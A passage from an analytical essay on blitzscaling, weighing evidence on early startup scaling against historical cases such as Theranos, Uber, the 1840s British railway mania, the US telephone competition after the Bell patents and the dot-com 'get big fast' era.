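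### Scooter injuries

Hospitals began to see injured scooter riders almost at once. Two emergency departments in southern California treated 249 people for scooter injuries between September 2017, when Bird launched nearby, and August 2018. About 40 percent had head injuries and 32 percent had broken bones, though doctors sent 94 percent of the patients home the same day. Only 4 percent of the riders were recorded as wearing a helmet. Twenty-one of the injured were not riding. Scooters hit 11 of them, and others tripped over parked scooters or hurt themselves lifting one.

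Scooter injuries rose from about 4,600 in 2014 to 14,700 in 2018, according to a national estimate based on a sample of hospitals. The estimate includes privately owned scooters and doesn't measure the risk per trip. Health officials in Austin, Texas, measured that risk by comparing injuries with the number of rides over three months in late 2018. They counted 20 injured people for every 100,000 trips. At that rate, the 38.5 million shared scooter trips that Americans took in 2018 would have led to about 7,700 injuries, roughly half the national estimate.

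A third of the injured riders the Austin officials interviewed were on their first ride. A company growing very quickly has an unusually large share of beginners among its customers, so rapid growth may itself have raised the injury rate. A cap on the number of scooters would slow the arrival of beginners and give a city time to build bike lanes and decide where riders should park.

### Theranos and errors that can't be undone

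Hoffman's announcement of the Stanford class listed Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, among the speakers. Theranos promised to run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Chris Yeh interviewed Holmes for the fourteenth session, which Greylock's podcast, Greymatter, later released as *Elizabeth Holmes on Managing Product Strategy, Regulation, and the Media*. In October 2015, while the course was under way, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's technology did not work as claimed.

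Theranos had much in common with the companies that Pollman and Barry describe. It ran its tests under rules that let laboratories use methods they had developed themselves, usually without review by the US Food and Drug Administration. It also lobbied for a 2015 Arizona law that let people order blood tests without a doctor. Meanwhile, it offered tests in Walgreens pharmacies. According to the press reports summarised in MetaFilter's *Theranos Voids Two Years of Edison Blood-Test Results* (2016), it later threw out every result from its Edison machines for 2014 and 2015 and sent doctors and patients tens of thousands of corrected reports.

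In the title of a later essay on Theranos, Hoffman asked whether the company was a case of blitzscaling, "blitzfailing" or "blitzfrauding". He concluded that the alleged lies made it an exception to blitzscaling rather than an example of it. US regulators said Theranos had claimed annual revenue of $100 million when it had made about $100,000. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients.

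Hoffman's definition partly supports this verdict, since managers who know that a machine gives wrong answers are not acting under uncertainty. Theranos also relied on famous board members and on investors with little experience of technology, which Hoffman says looked like a danger sign at the time. But fraud doesn't account for all of the harm. An honest company that rushed an unreliable test into pharmacies to meet a deadline would also have misled patients, and its founder might have believed the faults were temporary.

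Launching early is a poor way to find errors that users can't see and the company can't reverse. The usual case for it is that users will reveal what needs fixing, as a passenger can when a car doesn't come. A patient usually can't tell that a blood test is wrong, so Theranos could have had satisfied customers and bad results at the same time. Correcting a result two years later also doesn't undo the effects of treatment the patient took or went without in the meantime.

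Hoffman suggests that Theranos could have opened in Walgreens with ordinary blood draws and standard Siemens machines, then switched to its own technology once that worked. Customers would still have had a convenient service. Theranos could still have grown quickly, though with less to distinguish it from other laboratories and probably at a much lower valuation.

### From pirate to navy

In the summer of 2017 Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, after a year of lawsuits, investigations and complaints of sexual harassment. The public had also learned that Uber used a program called Greyball to show some officials a fake version of its app so that they couldn't catch its drivers. That October, Hoffman (2017) welcomed the appointment in *Uber Needs to Transition from “Pirate” to “Navy”* and argued that the company had to become more disciplined.

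Hoffman explained the pirate metaphor more fully in *Bringing a culture back from the brink*, a Masters of Scale interview with Khosrowshahi. A young startup has to act quickly, break rules and take risks, as pirates do. But a few pirate ships can't hold a large territory, so a growing company needs clear rules, lines of communication and a long-term strategy. Hoffman distinguishes ethical pirates, who ignore convention but follow a moral code, from criminal ones, who only want to take things for themselves, and says founders should ask which kind they are.

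This is sensible management advice, but it is a weak safeguard for anyone else. Most founders will consider themselves ethical. A company that waits until it is large to become disciplined may also be too popular to ban by then. Uber was already in more than 600 cities when Hoffman wrote.

London tested the new approach almost immediately. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing, among other things, its failure to report serious crimes properly. More than 800,000 people signed a petition supporting Uber, but the authority didn't change its decision. Khosrowshahi apologised and Uber appealed. Its roughly 40,000 London drivers were allowed to keep working during the appeal. Uber changed its procedures and accepted in court that the refusal had been justified. In June 2018 the court granted it a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five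 years.

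## How companies that grew early fared

Uber and Airbnb are well known because they became large, so their histories are a poor guide to what usually happens when a company expands early. A better guide would include the companies that expanded just as early and then closed.

### The charge of survivorship bias

In early 2019 O'Reilly wrote that there was a strong case for calling blitzscaling "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy". Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing lessons from winners alone. Suppose 1,000 startups expand recklessly and 10 become giants, while another 1,000 expand carefully and 20 become giants. Someone who studied only the 10 reckless giants might recommend moving fast, although the careful startups were twice as likely to become giants.

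O'Reilly also doubts that the most famous survivors blitzscaled. Amazon raised only $108 million of venture capital before it went public, and later borrowed billions against the cash its business generated. On this view, very fast growth usually results from a good product and business model, and Hoffman and Yeh have mistaken it for the cause.

Some of O'Reilly's own experience supports the other side. In 1993 his company launched GNN, the first web portal, and two years later sold it to AOL rather than give up control to investors. Yahoo, founded a year after GNN, took venture money and overtook AOL. Netscape, which had raised tens of millions of dollars, beat O'Reilly's web server software in a similar way. Yahoo and Netscape later lost to other companies, but in both cases the better-funded company won at first. The self-funded businesses that O'Reilly admires, such as the email company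 Mailchimp, are also survivors.

Hoffman and Yeh don't seem to have answered O'Reilly directly, but their book contains a good reply. They recommend blitzscaling only under certain conditions, and they warn that it can end in disaster. In a passage O'Reilly quotes, they write that venture capitalists want exponential growth even if it "increases the chances that the business will fail". We should therefore expect many failures if their doctrine is right. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the successes were no larger or more common than they would have been at a slower pace. To support it, Hoffman and Yeh would have to show that the successes were larger or more common, which success stories alone can't establish.

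### The timing of the first hires

In *When do startups scale?*, the management professors Lee and Kim (2024) studied 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 US startups founded after 2010, including some that failed. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Lee ran a startup as a student, followed investors' advice to move fast, and blames that advice for the company's failure.

In Lee and Kim's framework, a startup first experiments by testing and changing its business idea, then scales by hiring people and committing money to the idea it has chosen. Companies don't announce when they start scaling, so Lee and Kim dated it by the first job posting for a manager or a salesperson. On average, that posting came four years after founding.

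Startups that scaled within six to 12 months of their founding were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail than those that scaled later. This difference is relative, so if 30 of every 100 later scalers failed, for example, 36 to 42 of every 100 early ones would. Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scalers were more likely to be bought or to go public.

Lee and Kim describe the timing of scaling as a choice between what they call imitation risk and commitment risk. A startup that waits gives rivals time to copy it, while one that hurries may commit itself to an idea that turns out to be wrong. Their further analyses suggest that the added commitment risk of scaling early outweighs the protection from imitators.

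They also found that early scalers were less likely to use A/B testing, in which a company shows users different versions of a product and compares the results. This fits the idea that hurried companies stop learning too soon, but it is not conclusive, because a founder who doesn't test products may also be careless about other things.

The Strategic Management Society reports that startups with no competitors when they entered their market tended to scale later than startups in established markets, even though they might seem to have the most to gain from growing before anyone copied them. They may have had more to learn about what customers wanted.

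Platforms, which connect groups of users such as riders and drivers, scaled early more often than other startups, and the link between early scaling and failure was especially strong among them. This result is the hardest to reconcile with Hoffman's argument, because platforms usually have the network effects that are supposed to favor fast growth. Lee and Kim were surprised, since platforms "have been the foundation of the blitzscaling argument".

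In a market that only one platform can win, most contenders will fail whatever they do. That could explain a high failure rate among platforms, but not why those that scaled early did worse than the others. Early scalers may have chosen the most crowded markets, or they may have paid to attract users before they knew how to keep them.

### What the job postings can prove

Lee and Kim write that early scaling is "positively associated" with failure, but this doesn't prove that it causes failure. Weak companies may scale early, as when a founder whose product isn't selling hires a sales team instead of fixing the product. Such a company would probably have failed anyway. The association could also understate the harm of scaling early. In Lee's account, founders typically scale too soon because early demand has excited them and helped them raise money, so early scalers may start out with better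 prospects than other startups.

Age can also distort the comparison. A company that begins to scale in its fourth year has already survived three years, so early scaling will look more dangerous than it is unless researchers compare companies that have reached the same age.

Job postings are also an indirect measure of expansion. Founders may recruit their first manager from among their friends, and an app that spreads by word of mouth can have millions of users before it needs a salesperson. More importantly, the study measures how early a company began to expand, whereas blitzscaling refers to how fast it expands and how much waste it accepts. A company can post a job without expanding nearly as fast as Airbnb, which opened nine foreign offices in a year. A startup that experimented for four years and then outspent all its rivals would be a late scaler in this study but a blitzscaler by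 Hoffman's definition.

Lee's example of patience, the online pharmacy PillPack, shows that a company can wait to expand and then grow quickly. Its founders started it in 2013, experimented for several years and began hiring heavily in 2016. By 2018 it had passed $100 million in revenue and Amazon had bought it.

Lee and Kim advise founders to find product-market fit before scaling, which is also one of the three conditions Hoffman gave in 2019. Their results are evidence mainly against Hoffman's looser remark that a company starts blitzscaling while still working on its business plan.

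A venture investor could object that averages don't matter much, because a fund's returns depend on one or two huge successes. If early scaling produced even a few more of these, a fund could benefit even though more of its companies failed. Lee and Kim's finding on exits only partly answers this objection, because they counted both small sales and enormous public listings as exits. Very large successes are also so rare that even a sample of 38,000 startups might not show a difference in how often they occur.

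Lee accepts two exceptions. Early scaling may suit founders who want to exploit a trend and sell the company within a couple of years. It may also suit markets where a company needs a monopoly to have any advantage, though Lee questions how many businesses are like that. Uber and the delivery company DoorDash took more than ten years to become profitable, and Lee says they were "fortunate to ride that low-interest environment". Cheap capital may well have kept some early scalers alive, but the startups in the study also date from after 2010, when money was cheap for most of the decade, and those that scaled early still failed more often.

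### Bigger successes in hot markets

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) measured the size of startups' successes. They followed 12,285 US startups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had become of them by the end of 2010. They compared startups first funded in hot markets, when investors were backing many new companies, with those first funded in quieter times.

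| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups first funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from first three years after funding* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Companies that went public only.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in hot markets back riskier and more original companies, which are more likely to fail but achieve more when they succeed. The companies that succeeded were worth more, and other inventors cited their patents more often. The failures are usually blamed on investors getting careless in a boom and funding worse companies, but that alone would have made the successful companies less valuable too.

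It is less clear that the bigger successes made up for the extra failures. Multiplying the share of startups that went public by their average value gives about $38 million for each startup funded in active quarters and $26 million in quiet ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also made a stricter comparison, which allowed for differences such as industry, the year of listing and the money raised. In that comparison, moving from a fairly quiet quarter to a fairly busy one raised the chance of failure from 20 to 35 percent and the value at listing by only $54 million. Applying that difference to the average listing value of $311 million gives about $34 million per startup for active quarters and $37 million for quiet ones. This rough calculation ignores companies sold to other companies, but it suggests that investors as a whole gained little from the extra risk.

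Experienced investors seem to have done better. Individual venture firms changed what they funded when markets were hot, and the larger successes went mainly to those that had made at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced firms also had more failures in hot markets, without clearly bigger successes to make up for them.

Riskier startups might attract money, rather than money leading investors to take more risk. To test which was happening, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies, mostly with borrowed money. Pension funds and endowments often decide how much to invest in buyout and venture funds together, so venture funds tend to raise more when buyout funds do, whether or not there are promising startups to back. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used buyout fundraising from one to two years earlier to isolate changes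 in venture investment caused by the supply of money, the effects on failure and value were larger. This suggests that plentiful money itself made investors bolder. The method assumes that buyout fundraising doesn't rise for reasons that also make later startups riskier, but general optimism about technology might do both.

The dot-com boom explains only part of the pattern. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out startups first funded from 1998 to 2000, the effect on failure fell by more than half, but the effect on value at listing hardly changed.

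Among the evidence on early growth, this study most strongly supports the idea that plentiful capital helps new technology. But it covers which companies got money, and a company funded in a hot market could still have grown slowly. All the funding also came before the policy rate reached zero.

### Making each sale profitable first

Fast early growth may not be necessary even for exceptional success. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (Tidhar, Hallen and Eisenhardt, 2025) compared three pairs of promising startups, each pair with a different business model, to explain why some grow into mature companies and others don't. According to the Foster School of Business' *Startups Best Off Building Business, Not Chasing Buzz*, all six companies were in online fashion and had plenty of funding, and the study traced them for about a decade.

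The successful companies deliberately delayed growth until they had learned to earn a profit on each sale. An earlier draft by Tidhar and Eisenhardt (2020) describes them slowly designing a simple, profitable core transaction. They invested for the long term in skills and systems that supported profit, and later used these to launch new products.

STVP's *The importance of unit economics* (2024), a clip from a Stanford talk, argues that a company that grows before fixing its unit economics gets used to growing and then finds it very hard to go back and repair them. Investors who encouraged growth at the start begin to ask for profit around the Series C round. They will wait longer if the market is as big as Uber's, but most startups aren't in such a market. Cheap capital probably postpones the demand for profit, which gives a company more time to either fix or ignore its unit economics.

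Six companies can show how this approach can work, but they are too few to show how often it does. The approach also suits fashion better than some other businesses. A company that sells dresses can tell from its first order whether it makes money, while a social network may have nothing to sell until millions of people have joined. Unlike these fashion companies, PayPal grew first and fixed its losses later.

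### Companies last funded in 2021

In 2021, with the policy rate near zero, US startups raised more than twice as much as in 2020. Many of them are still private. In August 2026, Dina reported in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 were reselling at a median discount of 59.1 percent from their price in that round.

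The figure comes from Forge, a platform where employees and early investors sell shares in private companies. *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026) gives the discounts for other years.

| Year of last funding round | Median resale discount |
|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 46% |
| 2019 | 60% |
| 2020 | 31% |
| 2021 | 59% |
| 2022 | 54% |
| 2023 | 45% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 5% |
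| 2026 | 0% |

The discounts seem to depend at least as much on the time since a company's last round as on the interest rate when that round took place. The discount for companies that last raised money in 2019, when the policy rate was at least 1.5 percent all year, is as large as the discount for 2021, and the 2020 discount is much smaller. If near-zero rates were the main reason for the discounts, those for 2020 and 2021 should be the largest.

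One reason is that companies move between the groups. A startup that raised money in 2021, did well and raised more in 2025 now belongs to the 2025 group. Those left in the 2021 group either didn't need more money or couldn't get it at a price they liked. So the 59 percent discount does not apply to all companies funded in 2021, and it probably makes them look worse than they are. Companies that have closed have no shares to trade, so leaving them out has the opposite effect. Dina writes that two companies with the same revenue can sell at different prices just because they last raised money in different years, but this ignores how much the companies in each group differ.

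The resale price is an uncertain guide to even a single company's value. Buyers often have no right to see the company's accounts, and some sellers are employees who need cash for a wedding or a house. The Forge figures include every trade since a company's last round, so some of the prices may be years old. Resold shares may also lack the protections that came with the newest shares. Gornall and Strebulaev's average estimate implies that common shares are worth 36 percent less than the headline price from the start. But shares in recently funded companies resell with almost no discount, so either this effect is smaller now or strong demand for shares in AI companies is offsetting it.

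PitchBook also estimates what companies would be worth if they raised money today, using their number of employees and the prices of similar companies, according to Axios' *VC-backed unicorns are losing their horns* (2026). PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* estimates that, at the end of 2025, companies that last raised money in 2021 were worth an average of 68 percent less than their last valuation. Nobody paid these estimated prices, but resale prices also indicate that the old valuations are far too high.

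Many of those valuations are still in use. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that 41 percent of unicorns had not raised money since at least 2022. According to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026), 473 unicorns survive from the 2021 group worldwide, and over three-quarters of them still have a valuation from before 2023. If those valuations held until exit, investors would make about three times their money. If a quarter of them fell by 30 to 40 percent, which is less than the resale discounts, PitchBook expects investors to make closer to twice their money.

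EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (2026) counted 15 unicorn exits in the third quarter of 2026, ten of them below the company's last private valuation. Garfinkle's *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (2026) reports that Airtable, which makes software for building databases, was worth $11.7 billion in 2021 and sold for $1.28 billion. The buyer, the Italian software company Bending Spoons, also agreed to buy Miro, which makes an online whiteboard for remote teams.

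Miro raised its last funding round in January 2022, two months before the policy rate began to rise. According to *Miro被收购* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), its valuation had risen from $750 million to $17.5 billion in less than two years, and was 58 times its revenue of about $300 million. Miro hired heavily and opened offices around the world. In September 2026 Bending Spoons (2026) announced a deal that valued Miro's shares at about $1.79 billion, 90 percent less than in 2022, so investors who bought in the 2022 round lost most of their money. But Miro's recurring revenue had reached around $600 million a year, roughly twice its revenue at the peak valuation, and it had nearly 4 million paying users, more than ever before.

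## Fast expansion before 2008, from railways to dot-coms

Miro's investors lost most of their money on a product that people kept using. British railway shareholders had much the same experience in the 1840s, when there were no venture funds and safe bonds paid about 3 percent.

### The railway mania of the 1840s

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, estimates that British railway investment was about £44 million in 1847, or 7.3 percent of national output. By comparison, US venture investment was about 1.5 percent of national output in 2021.

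Almost all the railway money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Pension funds did not exist, so railway companies advertised their shares directly to the public. Emily Brontë managed the sisters' investments and read every railway notice in the newspapers. Buyers paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, which the company called in once Parliament had approved its line and construction had begun.

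Government bonds yielded close to 3 percent, and investors thought 5 percent a good return on ordinary company shares. Odlyzko argues that they were drawn to railways by the hope of 10 percent, which a few early lines had achieved. Borrowing was also becoming cheaper. *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’* (Campbell, 2010) reports that in 1844 the main 3 percent government bond reached its face value for the first time in over a century. That year the Bank of England also said it would cut its lending rate by 1.5 percentage points. But prices were roughly stable over the long run, so a 3 percent bond still paid about 3 percent after inflation, while lenders after 2008 often lost money after inflation.

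Walter Bagehot, who later edited the Economist, thought low yields made people reckless. Mauldin Economics' *John Bull and Two Percent* quotes a July 1852 article in which Bagehot repeated a saying that John Bull, the typical Englishman, "can stand a great deal, but he cannot stand two per cent". Bagehot wrote that people put their savings into "something impossible", such as a canal to Kamchatka, rather than accept so little.

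Bagehot was writing seven years after railway shares peaked, and government bond yields never fell to 2 percent during the mania. Britain had another railway mania of similar size in the 1860s, which is the subject of *Bagehot’s bubble failure*. The Bank of England's rate was often above 6 percent between 1864 and 1866, and it reached 10 percent in the crisis that ended the boom.

*Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019* (Quinn, Turner and Walker, 2025) gives Bagehot some support. It counts words such as "speculation" and "mania" in 1.2 million business articles from The Times. These words became more common after short-term rates fell, but the cumulative effect was statistically significant only after 33 months, and Quinn and colleagues don't claim that it is causal. If the typical delay is that long, the rate cut of 1844 came too late to explain a peak in August 1845. The index based on these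 counts also fell after 2007, through a decade of near-zero rates. Quinn and colleagues suggest that the financial crisis, tighter regulation and rising government debt held speculation down. But the index would miss much of the enthusiasm for private startups, whose shares the public couldn't buy.

Government policy also encouraged the boom. In an 1844 law, Parliament promised new lines at least 21 years without price controls or nationalisation. Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller (2024), in *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices*, found that railway shares rose unusually fast around news of this and other liberal reforms. They also describe new companies following reasoning similar to Hoffman and Yeh's, rushing to claim districts that no railway yet served and hoping to keep rivals out or sell to a larger company.

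Railway shares peaked about two months before the Bank of England raised its rate on 16 October 1845, so the rate rise can't have started their fall, although Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, links the two. Construction continued, and spending on it more than tripled between 1845 and 1847, because shareholders still owed instalments on lines that Parliament had approved. By October 1849 Odlyzko's index of share prices had fallen 64 percent from its peak. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, issued at £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20.

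### What the railway money built

The railway network grew from 2,148 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850, about 21 percent a year. Over the next decade it grew by less than 5 percent a year. This is fairly strong evidence that the mania brought railways to many places sooner, because railways can't spread by word of mouth and someone has to pay for the track before anyone can use it.

Investors built railways ahead of demand, which took several years to catch up. Revenue per mile fell by 18 percent between 1844 and 1850, but by 1860 it was higher than it had been before the railway mania.

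Railway investors lost money because nearly every forecast was too optimistic. According to Odlyzko, construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenues were 30 to 40 percent below forecast, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40 percent. These errors would have reduced the officially projected return from about 7 percent to around 2.5 percent, less than a government bond paid.

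Investors had some reason for their optimism. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes an earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, that was just as speculative but eventually made money for investors. Critics had predicted ruin then too. When they repeated their warnings in 1845, many people remembered that those who had held on to their shares after the first mania had done well.

Campbell goes further and argues that the 1840s mania was not a bubble in the economist's sense, in which prices depart from what the shares can be expected to earn. For each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, Campbell compared established railways with other companies, such as banks, canals and insurers. Railway shares were no more expensive than their dividends, later dividend growth and risk would justify. But investors in 1845 couldn't know how dividends would grow. Without that information, the railways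 do look overpriced for between 31 and 110 weeks. Campbell also studied only lines that were running by 1843 and the companies they merged into, while much of the wasted money went into new lines.

### Telephones after the Bell patents

Telephones in the United States spread quickly without one company outspending the rest. The Bell companies lost their monopoly when Alexander Graham Bell's two main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. According to the company history of AT&T, the Bell parent company, more than 6,000 independent telephone companies opened over the next ten years, and the number of telephones rose from 285,000 to 3.3 million.

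Much of the money for the independent telephone companies was local. Merchants and bankers financed exchanges in towns that Bell had neglected, and farmers formed cooperatives and strung their own wires, sometimes along fences. The country had no central bank, and sound long-term bonds yielded roughly 3 to 4 percent. Bell responded to the independents by cutting prices and expanding much faster than it had when it had a monopoly.

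For years Bell refused to connect most independent telephone companies to its lines, as Katz and Shapiro's model would predict for the company with the largest network. Many towns had two separate telephone systems, and a shop that wanted to reach everyone had to pay for both. But the separation also gave each company a reason to sign up people who had no telephone, because every new subscriber made its system more useful relative to its rival's.

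Bell eventually prevailed over the independent telephone companies. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan took control of its parent company, AT&T, in 1907, and AT&T bought many of its competitors. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, it agreed to connect the remaining independents to its long-distance lines and to stop buying direct rivals without approval. The wires and telephones that competition had helped to fund remained in use, but most of the competition was gone.

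The telephone case is evidence against the idea that fast diffusion needs a single heavily funded company. But it differs from most startup markets because Bell had already spent 17 years showing that people would pay for the product. The independents took little risk on the technology, and a small exchange could cover its costs with a few hundred subscribers.

### "Get big fast" at 5 percent

In the late 1990s, US startups openly adopted a strategy much like blitzscaling, even though interest rates were far above zero. From mid-1995 to the end of 2000, the Federal Reserve's target rate stayed at or above 4.75 percent, and it reached 6.5 percent in May 2000. Inflation was mostly between 2 and 3 percent, so the real policy rate was about 3 percent. The Nasdaq still rose about fivefold between August 1995, when the browser company Netscape went public, and March 2000.

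Amazon was the model for fast expansion in the dot-com years. Robert Spector's 2000 history of the company is titled *Amazon.com: Get Big Fast*. Hoffman and Yeh call its growth in this period a prime example of blitzscaling, with staff rising from 151 in 1996 to 7,600 in 1999. They say revenue grew 322-fold over the same period, from $5.1 million to $1.64 billion. Amazon itself reported revenue of $15.7 million for 1996, which still makes the increase about 104-fold.

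Amazon was able to borrow cheaply despite high interest rates. In February 1999 it borrowed $1.25 billion at 4.75 percent, the same as the Federal Reserve's target rate at the time, although it was losing money and would not report a full-year profit until 2003. Lenders accepted such a low rate because they could exchange the bonds for Amazon shares, which they expected to rise. Enthusiasm for a company's shares can thus reduce its borrowing costs, much as a low policy rate is supposed to.

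Webvan, an online grocer, applied the same strategy to a business with much higher costs. It began deliveries around San Francisco in June 1999. Within weeks it had agreed to pay the engineering company Bechtel about $1 billion to build 26 automated warehouses across the country, before it knew whether the first one could make money. It went public in November, raising $375 million. Orders fell far short of what the warehouses could handle, and Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001 after losing more than $800 million.

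Hoffman and Yeh argue that a blitzscaler should concentrate its risks on a few hypotheses about the business and watch whether they hold, rather than "plunging ahead blindly" to get big fast. By that standard, Webvan's mistake was to commit to 26 warehouses before testing its main hypothesis in one. But few outsiders could have told which companies were taking risks carefully in 1999, when careful and reckless companies alike were growing fast and losing money.

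FreshDirect, a New York grocer, expanded more slowly than Webvan, which had tried to be first everywhere. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, describes how FreshDirect's founders worked from a single site in Queens, assembled each order in a way meant to reduce costs, and expected the method to take time to perfect. In online groceries at least, knowing how to fill an order cheaply was worth more than being first.

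### How the belief spread

Investors had little evidence that getting big fast worked. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) explains the strategy's popularity as a belief cascade, in which people copy one another and stop using their own knowledge.

Suppose each venture investor studies the market privately and has a two-in-three chance of being right about whether startups should launch big or small. The first two conclude "big" and invest on that basis. The third concludes "small", but follows the first two because they presumably both found evidence for "big". The fourth learns nothing from the third investor's choice, so even if its own research favors "small", it faces the same two-to-one evidence and follows too. Hundreds of investors could then back the same strategy based on two opinions that might both be wrong.

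A cascade lasts until results arrive, and internet companies had found a way to put off being judged on profits. After Christmas 1998, investors and the press judged online shops by their customers and sales, and most had done well. The shops then spent heavily on advertising and computers for Christmas 1999. Sales at least doubled, but this time people asked about profits, and few shops had any. Goldfarb and colleagues think this news helped bring down the stock market in early 2000.

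The cascade also made investments larger, with the average internet deal almost quadrupling after inflation between early 1996 and the summer of 2000. Venture investors funded about 50 internet companies a quarter in mid-1998 and 490 a quarter in early 2000.

When the belief collapsed, investors nearly stopped investing instead of switching to smaller, cheaper startups. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that outside investors withdrew their money altogether because they couldn't tell whether fund managers had changed their strategy.

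Interest rates do not explain the collapse in venture funding after the dot-com boom, because they were falling at the same time. The Federal Reserve cut its target rate from 6.5 percent to 3 percent in the first nine months of 2001 and to 1 percent by 2003, but no venture boom on the scale of 1999 followed.

### What happened to 788 internet companies

Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether getting big fast had been good advice. They used 1,142 business proposals sent to one venture fund in the north-eastern United States. The fund had turned down most of them, so the sample avoids much of the survivorship bias in stories about Amazon. After removing businesses that never opened or didn't depend on the internet, they followed the remaining 788 companies.

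By 2004, 48 percent of these dot-coms were still operating or had become part of another company, a better record than their reputation suggests. On average, about 14 percent closed each year. American carmakers closed at a rate of 15 percent a year from 1900 to 1909 and 21 percent a year in the shakeout that followed, and 30 percent of tyre makers closed in 1921 alone.

About 41 percent of the companies had raised money from private investors, including 14 percent from venture funds. These companies closed at much the same rate as those that had raised nothing. If venture investors picked better companies and large budgets helped them, funded companies should have lasted longer.

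Survival is a crude test, because an owner may keep running a small website that a venture fund would close. Goldfarb and colleagues so also estimated returns for the 138 companies that had raised at least $3 million. Half had closed by 2004. Investors' combined return on those and the 17 that had been sold or listed was minus 44.5 percent a year. Even if the other 52 eventually did as well as the average sale or listing, the overall return would be only 11.1 percent.

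These results mostly reflect the companies that copied the pioneers, since only 54 of the 788 had started before 1997. A study by Hendershott, which Goldfarb and colleagues cite, found that a dollar of venture money put into dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, but nearly all of the gain came from a handful of companies funded by 1997. Getting big fast may have been a good strategy for a few early companies but a poor one for the hundreds that followed.

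Goldfarb and colleagues conclude from the high survival rate that there may have been too few dot-coms. Someone who believed that the first big company would take the whole market had no reason to start a small one after a rival had raised $50 million. If they are right, this belief slowed the spread of internet businesses by discouraging smaller competitors, a harm that the usual case for blitzscaling leaves out. Their evidence is thin, because they infer the missing companies from the survival of the others.

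O'Reilly remembers the period more fondly, as one in which most dot-coms used very little capital by later standards, investors spread their money over thousands of companies, and a few came to dominate only after a decade or more of competition. Google is the usual example of a winner that needed little venture money. The sample of 788 is consistent with this account, since 59 percent reported no outside funding and those with venture money had raised an average of $23.5 million, about a thousandth of what Uber later raised.

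The number of people using the internet kept rising through the crash. In Pew's surveys, about one American adult in seven was online in 1995, half were in 2000, and about two-thirds were by 2005. The boom also left behind a great deal of long-distance fibre-optic cable. Odlyzko ranks the investment in this cable and the auction of European mobile phone licences as the era's two largest investment disasters. Each cost roughly 100 billion dollars or euros, but later companies could use the cable to carry traffic, while the auctions mainly moved money from telephone companies to governments.

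### Two theories of technology manias

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez treats manias as a normal stage in the spread of major technologies. She identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century. As the industries of one revolution mature, their owners run out of profitable places to invest and put their idle money into the next technology. Speculators fund far more of its infrastructure than anyone can yet use. After a crash and some institutional reform, ordinary businesses put that infrastructure to work, and the technology spreads through the whole economy.

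Perez's theory fits the railways well, since Britain grew rapidly for 25 years after the crash of the late 1840s. Perez also offers a reason for low returns on safe investments that has little to do with central banks. But the theory rests on only five revolutions, whose dates are open to argument, so it can be made to fit almost any boom. The venture boom after 2008 is a difficult case because it came a decade after the dot-com crash, when by Perez's account speculation should have given way to steadier growth. Perez later argued that the crashes of 2000 and 2008 were two halves of a single turning point, which better accounts for the timing but makes the theory harder to disprove.

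Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, asked why some new technologies produce bubbles and others don't. They compared dozens of technologies from the past 150 years and found four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- great uncertainty about how the technology will make money
- companies devoted to that technology, whose shares people can buy
- many inexperienced investors
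- a story about the future that is easy to tell and believe

Railways in 1845 and internet companies in 1999 met all four conditions. The independent telephone companies arguably met only one or two, since Bell had removed most of the uncertainty and many of their shares never traded outside the local town. That may be why telephones spread so fast without a comparable national mania.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's theory is easier to test than Perez's because it includes technologies that had no bubble. It explains less about what a bubble leaves behind, which is the stronger part of Perez's account. Neither theory requires near-zero interest rates. The startups of the 2010s also lacked one of Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions for most of their existence, because ordinary people couldn't buy their shares. Uber's, for example, weren't available to the public until 2019. Large institutions new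 to venture investing, such as mutual funds and SoftBank, may have been the inexperienced investors instead.

### What was new after 2008

| | Who paid | Interest rates | Spread | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **British railways, 1844–50** | Individual shareholders | About 3% on government bonds | 2,148 to 6,621 miles | A national network |
| **US telephones, 1894–1904** | Local investors, cooperatives and Bell | Roughly 3–4% on sound bonds | 285,000 to 3.3 million telephones | Wires and exchanges, later mostly under Bell |
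| **US dot-coms, 1995–2000** | Venture funds and stock market investors | Policy rate of 4.75–6.5% | One adult in seven online to one in two | Fibre, and about half of the companies |
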